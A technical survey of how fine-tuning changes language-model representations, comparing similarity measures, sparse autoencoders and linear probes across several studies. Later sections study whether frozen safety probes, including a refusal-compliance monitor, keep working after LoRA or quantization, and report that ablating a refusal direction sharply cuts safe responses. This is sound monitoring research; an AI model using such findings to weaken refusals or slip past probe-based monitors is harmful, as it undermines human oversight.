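Billa ran a smaller test of the same idea, placing LoRA weights in the layers that had changed most. This beat a random choice of layers in five of six comparisons in Mamba, but the results in BERT-base were mixed. Spreading the weights over all layers usually worked best in both models. A large change in late activations may partly be the accumulated effect of useful changes in earlier layers, so it is a poor guide to which layers to train.

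Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models to test more directly which layers matter. In their OLMo2-13B example on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Such small differences only weakly support any account of what each part of the network does.

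### Distortion and forgetting

Fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others. In PEFT-Arena, Huang and colleagues tested whether changes in representation geometry track this forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics or medicine, and defined forgetting as the drop in average score on three general tests covering instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. They then compared the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on questions from the same tests.

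Unlike Billa's version of Procrustes distance, theirs, the Procrustes residual, doesn't scale the fine-tuned table to a fixed size, so a uniform stretch counts as change. Gram distortion measures how much the cosine similarities between pairs of inputs have changed. The researchers correlated these two measures and CKA with forgetting across 20 SFT models and eight locations in the networks.

| Measure | Correlation with forgetting | Rank correlation |
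|---|---|---|
| Procrustes residual | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Gram distortion | 0.485 | 0.361 |
| CKA | −0.761 | −0.711 |

More distortion went with more forgetting on all three measures. The evidence is limited, however, because the eight locations measured in each model share one forgetting score, which leaves only 20 separate outcomes from two base models.

The averages for five training methods at one location explain the correlations. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies the original weights by trainable rotations. PiSSA and MiLoRA are versions of LoRA. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions of the original weights, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest.

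| Method | Procrustes residual | Gram distortion | CKA | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.250 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.866 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

All three measures place OFT at one end and PiSSA at the other. They barely distinguish the methods in between, whose forgetting differs by less than 1.5 points. The measures work better for identifying a badly distorted model than for comparing two similar ones.

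On mathematics with Qwen, OFT's low distortion was not simply a result of training the model less. One OFT model gained 11.6 points on mathematics and lost 2.6 on the general tests, while a LoRA model with slightly more trainable weights gained 7.2 and lost 7.8. Full fine-tuning gained the most, at 15.3 points, but also lost the most, at 12.7.

GRPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen's general score rose by 1.7 points with GRPO but fell by 12.7 with SFT. However, the researchers compared activations only for the SFT models, so these results can't show whether GRPO causes less forgetting because it preserves the geometry.

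### Persistent homology during training

Persistent homology joins any two points closer than a distance ε and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in as ε grows from zero. This record, called a barcode, describes the shape of the point cloud at every scale, and the distance between two barcodes measures how much that shape has changed.

The four prompts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a loop when ε reaches 1.41, and the loop fills in when ε reaches 2. Shifting or rotating the points leaves the barcode unchanged, but doubling unit 1's activations removes the loop. Swapping prompts 1 and 3 also leaves the barcode unchanged, because a barcode doesn't record which point belongs to which input. Persistent homology therefore misses the rearrangement that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all detect.

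Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used barcodes to follow four models through LoRA fine-tuning. TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B started as base models, while Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model for helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture of the two, using a dataset of human preferences about assistant answers. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts and recorded the last token's activation at five depths.

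The barcodes changed quickly at first and then settled. To test whether this pattern was more than chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, a larger share of the change occurred in the first third of training than expected from shuffling. During the early rapid change, the three training goals had almost indistinguishable effects on the barcodes. The effects diverged later, mainly in how far the barcodes moved, and harmlessness training generally moved them furthest.

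On harmful prompts, the three base models' refusal rates stayed at about 2 to 3%, even as their geometry changed. Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40%, depending on the training goal. Persistence entropy, which measures how spread out the clusters' merging distances are, fell in the base models and rose in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' starting points, but Phi-3, the only instruction-tuned model of the four, also comes from a different family, which could also explain them.

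The base models' behaviour changed during training, although their refusal rates stayed steady. Their next-token probabilities shifted, and the barcodes changed fastest at about the same time or slightly earlier. A refusal rate counts only one kind of answer, and training had little existing refusal behaviour to strengthen in these models.

Simpler measures also detected the early burst. The total variance, the average distance between points and the movement of the average activation all peaked and then returned to their usual levels, while the barcodes' loops kept changing. Some of that change may be noise, since even small movements of the points alter some loops. None of the simpler measures tracks individual inputs, so the comparison can't show that persistent homology detected anything that CKA or RSA would have missed.

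### Fair comparisons between networks

| Networks | Fine-tuning | Measures | Main finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sentence inference, question answering, parsing | RSA | Top layers change most, but parsing changes layers from 4 or 5 upwards | Merchant and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA | Twelve language tasks | CKA | Late layers of the first two become alike and unlike the base model; ELECTRA differs | Phang and colleagues |
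| BERT-base | Word-labelling tasks | Distances between label clusters | Top layers change most but keep much of their layout | Zhou and Srikumar |
| 15 models in four architecture families | Language modelling, span filling, SimCSE and others | Procrustes, CKA | Change increases towards the output in 189 of 190 standard runs | Billa |
| OLMo2 (1B to 32B), Mistral-7B | Instruction tuning | CKA, cosine similarity, average shift | Last layers change most, but training inner layers works best | Zhao and colleagues |
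| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | SFT on mathematics or medicine | Procrustes, CKA, Gram distortion | More distortion goes with more forgetting | Huang and colleagues |
| TinyLlama, Gemma-3-1B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini | LoRA for helpfulness and harmlessness | Persistent homology | Geometry changes early; refusals rise only in Phi-3 | Malhotra and colleagues |

The direction of these findings is easier to compare than their size. CKA was 0.94 in OLMo2-32B and 0.86 in the PEFT-Arena LoRA models, but the networks, inputs, training and measurement locations all differed, so the gap doesn't mean that LoRA changed the models more. The safest comparison uses one base model, one set of inputs and one measure, and varies only the fine-tuning. PEFT-Arena comes close when it compares OFT with LoRA on the same network and task.

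To compare fine-tuning across different networks, researchers should first measure how far each fine-tuned model is from its own base, then compare those changes. Network width can still distort the result. With 290 inputs, two unrelated sets of activations have an expected CKA of about 0.15 if they use 50 directions equally, but 0.41 if they use 200. A complete loss of similarity would therefore look smaller in the wider network. The unbiased version of CKA largely removes this difference.

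Layers are easy to match between a model and its base. For networks of different depths, it is reasonable to match layers by relative depth, so layer 3 of 12 corresponds to layer 6 of 24. The last layer is worth reporting separately because its activations feed the output directly and because, in OPT, it accounted for all the change CKA could detect. Leaving it out would make the network with the most concentrated change appear unchanged.

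Different tokenisers split the same sentence into different tokens, so the rows of token-level tables don't correspond across networks. Using one row per sentence solves this, but each row must then represent either the last token or an average over tokens, and the choice must be the same for every network compared. A fine-tuned model and its base seldom have this problem because they normally share a tokeniser.

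The amount of training is the hardest thing to equalise. Phang and colleagues allowed each task up to 10,000 steps with four examples per step. That is about 16 passes through RTE, their smallest inference task, but about a tenth of a pass through MNLI. Billa trained BERT for three passes under standard conditions and one under the equal-step control, so the two slopes for BERT reflect this difference in training as well as the control. Matching networks on steps, passes or weight change can give different answers, so the most informative comparison is to save several checkpoints and plot geometric change against training loss. A difference between networks also has to exceed the spread between repeated runs of each.

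Using a different **input set** can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. When Billa replaced his mathematical texts with Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base's slope for span filling fell from 0.234 to 0.167, while its slope for next-sentence prediction rose from 1.164 to 1.290. The ranking of all five objectives stayed the same. Rankings within one network may therefore carry over to other inputs better than the slope values do, but Merchant and colleagues' results are a reason to test on both text about the fine-tuning topic and unrelated text.

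### When measures disagree

CKA and Procrustes distance gave slopes of the same sign in all 226 of Billa's runs on the small models. In BERT-base, RSA reversed the order that these two measures gave SimCSE and Barlow Twins. The two training methods' slopes differed by less than 0.03, so it is sensible to treat them as tied.

In PEFT-Arena, LoRA distorts the model more than full fine-tuning according to Procrustes distance and CKA, but less according to Gram distortion. Full fine-tuning also caused slightly more forgetting than LoRA. Gram distortion ranks all five methods in exactly the order of their forgetting at this location, but it has the weakest correlation with forgetting across all the models and locations. The five averages alone favor Gram distortion and the correlations alone favor CKA, but the gaps between LoRA, MiLoRA and full fine-tuning are too small to support either choice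 well.

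## Sparse features as a finer comparison

A similarity measure reduces a whole layer to one number, and a CKA of 0.86 doesn't show which concepts the model now handles differently. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each activation as a short list of features, many of which people can describe in words, so comparing the lists from before and after fine-tuning should show what changed.

### One dictionary for both models

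An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every feature *i* a score for the activation *x*, and a selection rule sets most of the scores to zero. The numbers that remain are the coefficients *c*. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its coefficient and adds up the results:

score of feature *i* = *eᵢ*·(*x* − *b*) + *aᵢ*

reconstruction = *b* + *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + …

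Training adjusts all of these weights, including the fixed vector *b*, to reconstruct activations closely with few active features. The dictionary has far more features than the layer has units. Gemma 3 1B's residual stream, for example, has 1,152 units, and Google's largest SAEs for that model have 262,144 features.

There are three common selection rules. ReLU keeps every positive score, TopK keeps the *k* largest positive scores, and JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

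To compare a base model with a modified version, researchers run the same text through both and pass both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model, with its weights fixed. Each feature has the same direction for both models, so researchers don't need to match features between them. The SAE works like thousands of frozen probes and, like them, can fit the modified model less well if its representations have changed.

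### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied this method to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained four copies of the model, each on a different task, with all weights trainable. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each: sentence inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth, calling software tools, had only 50.

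Chopra then took held-out texts from the same task, computed the cosine similarity between each token's activation before and after training, and averaged the results over tokens and texts. Chopra did the same for the SAE coefficients. The table gives the values at the end of training, using the largest SAEs.

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 7 | SAE, layer 13 | SAE, layer 22 |
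|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The raw cosine never falls below 0.960, while the SAE cosine falls as low as 0.557 in the paper's results table (the introduction gives 0.509). Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the raw geometry largely undisturbed and that the SAE reveals a hidden change in meaning. Both conclusions depend on how one interprets cosine similarity.

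### How large a change is 0.96?

An activation cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°. The distance between two vectors of equal length is √(2 − 2 × cosine) times that length, so a cosine of 0.96 gives a distance of 28% of the length, and the SAE cosine of 0.557 gives 94%. The features changed about three times as much as the activations, but a 28% change in the activations is not small.

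A large component shared by all inputs can hide even larger changes from cosine similarity. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an input-specific part of length 1, at right angles to each other. If fine-tuning replaces the input-specific part with another of the same length, at right angles to both, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 100/101, or about 0.99, even though nothing specific to the input remains. Centring the activations first removes the shared part and lowers the cosine to 0.

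Real language models have large shared components. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between random inputs of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers it examined. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models, and subtracts this baseline before making comparisons. If unrelated inputs had a cosine of 0.90 in Chopra's layer 22, a score of 0.96 would be only 60% of the way from unrelated to identical.

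In Gemma, the shared part may be smaller than that. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each token type in Gemma-2. In the deeper layers, the distance from these averages to their common centre was 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's distance from zero. At that ratio, a raw cosine of 0.96 would correspond to a centred cosine of about 0.87. Chopra's paper reports uncentred cosines and gives no baseline for unrelated inputs, so its tables don't show which figure is closer.

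Activations can be centred by subtracting the base model's average from both sets, which keeps any shift common to all inputs, or by subtracting each model's own average, which removes that shift. A report of centred cosines should therefore specify which average it used.

The SAE encoder subtracts *b* before computing any score. If *b* is close to the average activation, only the SAE comparison is roughly centred, and this difference could explain some of the gap between the SAE and raw columns.

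### How thresholds magnify small movements

The selection rule can widen the gap further. Suppose four features have a JumpReLU threshold of 1, and fine-tuning moves each score by 0.2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Score after | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Coefficient before | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | |
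| Coefficient after | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The scores have a cosine of 0.98, but the coefficients have a cosine of 0. With a ReLU rule, all four features would have stayed active, and the coefficients would also have had a cosine of 0.98.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in small Pythia models by switching off one feature at one layer and examining the SAE at the next. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the set of selected features changed in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. Their coefficients typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as their scores. In a ReLU pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Li also found that decoding the entering and leaving features back into an activation gives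 a larger change than the one in the model's activation. Li did not measure JumpReLU SAEs, which Chopra used, but their coefficients also jump at a threshold.

Ordinary changes in wording can also switch off many features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" in Gemma 3 270M, a smaller relative of Chopra's model. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. Of the lost features that had also been active at earlier layers, about 80% scored near zero at the noun, so the model was not strongly suppressing them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs show similar losses, mainly among rare features and those near the cutoff, when text is reworded without changing its meaning.

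A noise control would show how much of Chopra's drop comes from the SAE itself. For each base activation, the control would add a random vector with the same length as the change caused by fine-tuning, then pass the result through the same SAE. If the feature cosine also fell to about 0.56, the drop would be weak evidence about the specific effects of MultiNLI training. Chopra reports neither this control nor a repeat of the training with another seed.

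The tables contain some evidence that the SAE adds information. At layer 22, WildJailbreak training changed the raw activations slightly less than tool-calling training did (0.980 against 0.976), but it changed the features much more (0.707 against 0.873). If the SAE only magnified the raw change by a fixed factor, the order would not reverse. However, the two rows also come from different test texts, and the tool-calling row has only 13.

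### Which features changed

Chopra also subtracted the average change and searched for the main directions of what remained. The leading direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33% at layer 22. An average would miss all of this variation, as in the ±δ case. A few tokens with extreme activations, such as the one that marks the start of a text, might account for much of the layer 7 figure, and Chopra doesn't mention excluding them.

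To label the changes, Chopra nudged the base activations along selected directions, recorded which features switched on or off, and had a language model sort their descriptions into seven categories. The paper reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers, with 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps the ten most frequently switched features for each selected direction, so these counts only reflect the selection of three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines show the opposite pattern, with WildJailbreak changing layer 22 more than layer 7 on both measures.

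The category percentages are based on equally few features. "Code" makes up 40% of the affected features after MultiNLI training at layer 22, which is four out of ten.

### Feature drift

An SAE trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the model's activations after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning has not replaced the model's features. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that base SAEs worked about as well as chat SAEs in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base SAEs failed in Gemma v1 2B and on tokens with extreme activations, which made up fewer than 1% of tokens.

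In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on the base models at three depths. They measured unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses.

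| Change in the test | Increase in unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| From web text to chat text, both in the base model | About 5% |
| From the base model to the chat model, both on chat text | Another 2 to 3% |
| Both changes together | 7 to 8% |

Changing the text hurt SAE performance more than changing the model did. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models. The Qwen models showed almost no drop in performance, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

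Similar activations in the two models could be enough to explain these results. The researchers therefore ran identical web text through each pair and kept only tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. Features active in both models made up only 10 to 50% of those active in either. If each model had 100 active features, about 18 to 67 would be shared. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features remain after fine-tuning but fire on different inputs.

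The error ratio is an easy test to pass. If two activations have equal lengths and a cosine below 0.9, their squared distance is more than 20% of their squared length. Any SAE with a squared error of 10% of the squared length would score below 0.5, whichever features it used. The overlap is more informative, but it needs a baseline for how many features turn on or off when an activation moves the same distance for other reasons.

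In a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, researchers computed the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, a direction known to control refusal. They then tried to rebuild this direction from 64 base-SAE features, chosen by how much more they fired on harmful prompts. When they chose the features using the chat model's activations, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original, compared with 0.34 when they used the base model's activations. Only five features appeared in both sets.

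Adding the rebuilt chat direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base version had almost no effect. Removing the chat direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and removing the base version cut it to about 70%. The base dictionary therefore contains vectors that can steer refusal in the chat model. However, the chat features' advantage is partly built in because the target direction also came from the chat model's activations.

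*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives a more concrete example of drift, in an image-and-text network. Fine-tuning corrected one prediction by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening a "schooner" feature. The original SAE left at most 25% of the variance unexplained. But the training method penalised adding or removing features, which is partly why they survived.

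### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

Reconstruction can stay good while the features change a lot. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAE to Gemma 3 1B after setting half the model's weights to zero. With the simplest pruning method, which removes the smallest weights, the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5, yet unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 7.7%. A gentler method, Wanda, raised unexplained variance only to 2.4%. So Chopra's drop in feature similarity is compatible with Galichin's successful transfer.

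*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that if a linear autoencoder has perpendicular features, rotating them among themselves mixes the coefficients but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A single coefficient may therefore lose its meaning even though a probe that reads all the coefficients together loses no information.

Transfer also does not rule out new features. If fine-tuning added one new direction with 2% of the variance, a base SAE could miss it completely and unexplained variance would rise by only about two percentage points. Galichin and colleagues found roughly that increase when they switched models. A dictionary with a fixed set of features can describe a change only in terms of those features, so using one biases the comparison towards the conclusion that fine-tuning reuses existing features.

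### Dictionaries trained on the change itself

The alternative is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Jacob and Santiago tried this on a base model and its instruction-tuned version in *SAE on activation differences* and found it valuable for understanding what had changed. Prasanth K (2026) applied the idea to LoRA in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* and reached a conclusion opposite to feature drift.

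Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction examples. For each rank, at each of six layers, a new SAE with 16,384 features was trained to reconstruct the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. The paper treats this difference as the LoRA contribution alone, but at any layer it also includes the original layers' responses to changes in earlier layers.

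On held-out text, the new SAEs had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 times the length of the difference. Google's base SAEs had errors of 1.13 to 2.46 times that length, which is worse than predicting no change. Prasanth K also matched every new feature to the most similar base feature, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.071, and took this as evidence that LoRA creates feature structures that base-model tools may miss.

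The base SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, so testing them on differences between activations was unfair. The decoder adds a bias *b* to every reconstruction, but a difference between two activations has no such component. If no feature passes its threshold, the reconstruction is *b* alone, which may be longer than the difference. A fairer test would be to reconstruct the base and fine-tuned activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other, so that *b* cancels.

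The cosine of 0.071 should be compared with the best match among 16,384 random directions, because Prasanth K took the best match among that many features. The paper instead uses a baseline of about 0, which is the expected value for a single random pair. In 3,584 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random matches has a median cosine of about 0.066, and the paper's medians are 0.066 to 0.067. A second comparison, between the 256 main directions of each dictionary, gave an average angle of 74°, while two random sets of directions would give about 77°. Most of the new features thus match the base dictionary about as well as random directions do.

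Random-looking features could mean that LoRA uses new directions, or that the new SAEs learned little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE's loss can level off while its feature directions remain near their random starting values. Prasanth K's SAEs trained on only about a million token activations, with an average of 10 to 42 features active per token, so many of their feature directions may have barely moved.

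Even well-trained SAEs can learn different features from the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds. Only 42% of features had a close match in the other SAE for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. These shares are far above the 0.01 to 0.02% in the LoRA study, but longer training also increased the overlap, and the Pythia SAEs had trained on 8 billion tokens.

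Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two independently trained base SAEs. Both would have to be trained on the same small amount of data as the LoRA SAEs. If they also matched at about 0.07, the study's result would reflect how the SAEs were trained and would not be evidence that LoRA had created new features. The fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so any new features had no visible effect there.

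## Probes applied before and after fine-tuning

A linear probe tracks a single distinction, such as harmful versus harmless requests, rather than the thousands of concepts a sparse autoencoder covers. Researchers can freeze the probe, retrain it, or run a noise test, which measures how much random noise they can add to the activations before the probe fails. The five changes to the toy table affect the results of these three methods differently.

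| Change | Frozen probe, AUC | Frozen probe, accuracy at old cut-off | Retrained probe, accuracy | Noise that cuts retrained accuracy to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Common shift | 1 | 50% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Cancelling shifts | 1 | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Stretch (doubling) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Rearrangement | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Already below 60% |

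For the last column, every unit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Before fine-tuning, each input lies at distance 2 from the best boundary. With noise, it stays on the correct side with probability Φ(2/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% at σ = 7.9. The cancelling shifts leave every input on the correct side but reduce its distance from the best boundary to 1.41, so only the noise test detects them.

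### Frozen probes on updated chat models

Duan froze probes trained on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA additions merged into the original weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains LoRA additions on top of a quantized model.

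The four probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Duan calls the last probe the refusal-compliance monitor. Testing each probe at six layers, with five training samples per layer, gave 2,520 comparisons, all with a starting AUC of at least 0.75.

| Update | Comparisons | Median AUC change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
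|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 comparisons in these rows come from only 21 updated models, so they are not all independent. Merged LoRA reuses weights from the LoRA runs, which means the fine-tuning results come from eight training runs. Duan's 95% interval for large drops after LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, is too narrow because its calculation assumes the 720 comparisons are independent. Wider intervals would still separate fine-tuning from quantization, but they might not separate LoRA from QLoRA.

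What the probe detects matters as much as the kind of update.

| What the probe detects | Median starting AUC | Median AUC change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

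A third of the comparisons in each row involve quantized models, and only 16 of the 840 probes on those models had a large drop. On the fine-tuned models alone, 82 to 86% of the privacy probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8 to 12% of the refusal probes.

One possible reason is that some of the fine-tunes directly trained the models to rewrite personal information. But in a smaller follow-up, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including safety training. Duan also suggests, without testing it, that details such as an address or phone number may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad distinction like harmfulness.

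### Frozen probes on the successors of base models

Tsatsos found much smaller losses. For each of four base models without chat training, Tsatsos trained a probe to separate unsafe from safe requests and then applied it to two successors of that model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model, R1.

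The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests such as how to kill a Python process with requests about killing a person. Each test used kinds of prompts that were absent from the probe's training data. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are written to sound harmful.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest AUC, base → successor | OR-Bench AUC change |
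|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | +0.024 |
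| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | +0.011 |

With both models' units scaled by the base model's standard deviations, the difference of means rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. The rotation angle also poorly predicted which probes lost accuracy.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", to test whether the harmfulness direction had rotated unusually far. Under distillation, most of the control directions rotated about as far as the harmfulness direction, and the one for prompt length rotated further in every family. The harmfulness direction's rotation was therefore part of a wider change in the activations.

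Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed. In a preliminary run, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so a frozen probe was bound to work on them.

### The cost of a 30° rotation

Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let *d* be the distance between their means in units of that spread. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean *d* and standard deviation √2 in the same units, and AUC is the chance that it is above zero, so

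AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

If the classes are round clouds and the difference between their means rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the probe sees only cos θ of the separation. The spread along the probe's direction stays the same, which gives

AUC after rotation = Φ(*d* cos θ/√2)

At 30°, cos θ is 0.87. The next table applies this to the starting AUCs of Duan's four probes and gives the rotation that would lower each AUC by 0.05.

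| Probe | Starting AUC | AUC after a 30° rotation | Loss | Rotation needed to lose 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.010 | 50° |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.016 | 45° |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 0.918 | 0.028 | 38° |
| Personal information | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.035 | 36° |

The same rotation lowers the weakest probe's AUC more than three times as much as the strongest probe's. Part, but not all, of the difference between Duan's probes therefore comes from the AUC scale, which compresses changes near 1. In this model, lowering AUC by 0.089 from 0.848, the privacy probes' median, would take a rotation of about 47°, while the refusal probes' median loss would take much less than 30°. Duan did not measure angles, so these figures only express the AUC changes in a common unit.

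For a rotation of 30° to 35°, the calculation predicts that Tsatsos's frozen probes will keep 82 to 86% of the separation in the distilled models. They kept 88 to 98%, measured against a probe trained on each distilled model. The probes kept more than predicted in all four families, but each estimate is uncertain by at least ±0.11, and the test across families (p = 0.035) uses only four numbers.

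A frozen probe can keep most of the available class separation even when fine-tuning rotates the difference of means by 30°. Suppose two classes differ by 4 on unit 1, and each unit has a spread of 1 within each class. Fine-tuning then adds a difference of 2.3 on unit 2, which moves the difference of means from (4, 0) to (4, 2.3). A frozen probe that reads only unit 1 has the same AUC as before. A retrained probe could use both units and reach a separation of 4.6, so the frozen probe keeps 87% of the available separation. If unit 2 instead had a spread of 10, the new difference would be almost useless, and the frozen probe would keep more than 99%.

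Rotation can therefore occur when fine-tuning adds a new difference, as well as when an old one turns away from the probe. Tsatsos's results suggest that fine-tuning does add some new difference, since a probe trained on the successor did better than the base model's probe in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. The angle alone is not very informative. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the rotation was only 17°, yet the frozen probe kept just 88% of the available separation, and its AUC still rose by 0.027.

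### Why the two studies differ

The studies share only one prompt set, XSTest, and their results on it agree. Duan's refusal-compliance probe, which uses XSTest, had a median loss of only 0.005. Most of the large drops came from the probes for personal information and harmful requests, which used other datasets. Tsatsos's conclusion that frozen probes transfer is therefore well supported for distinctions like those in XSTest, but it has little bearing on a privacy probe.

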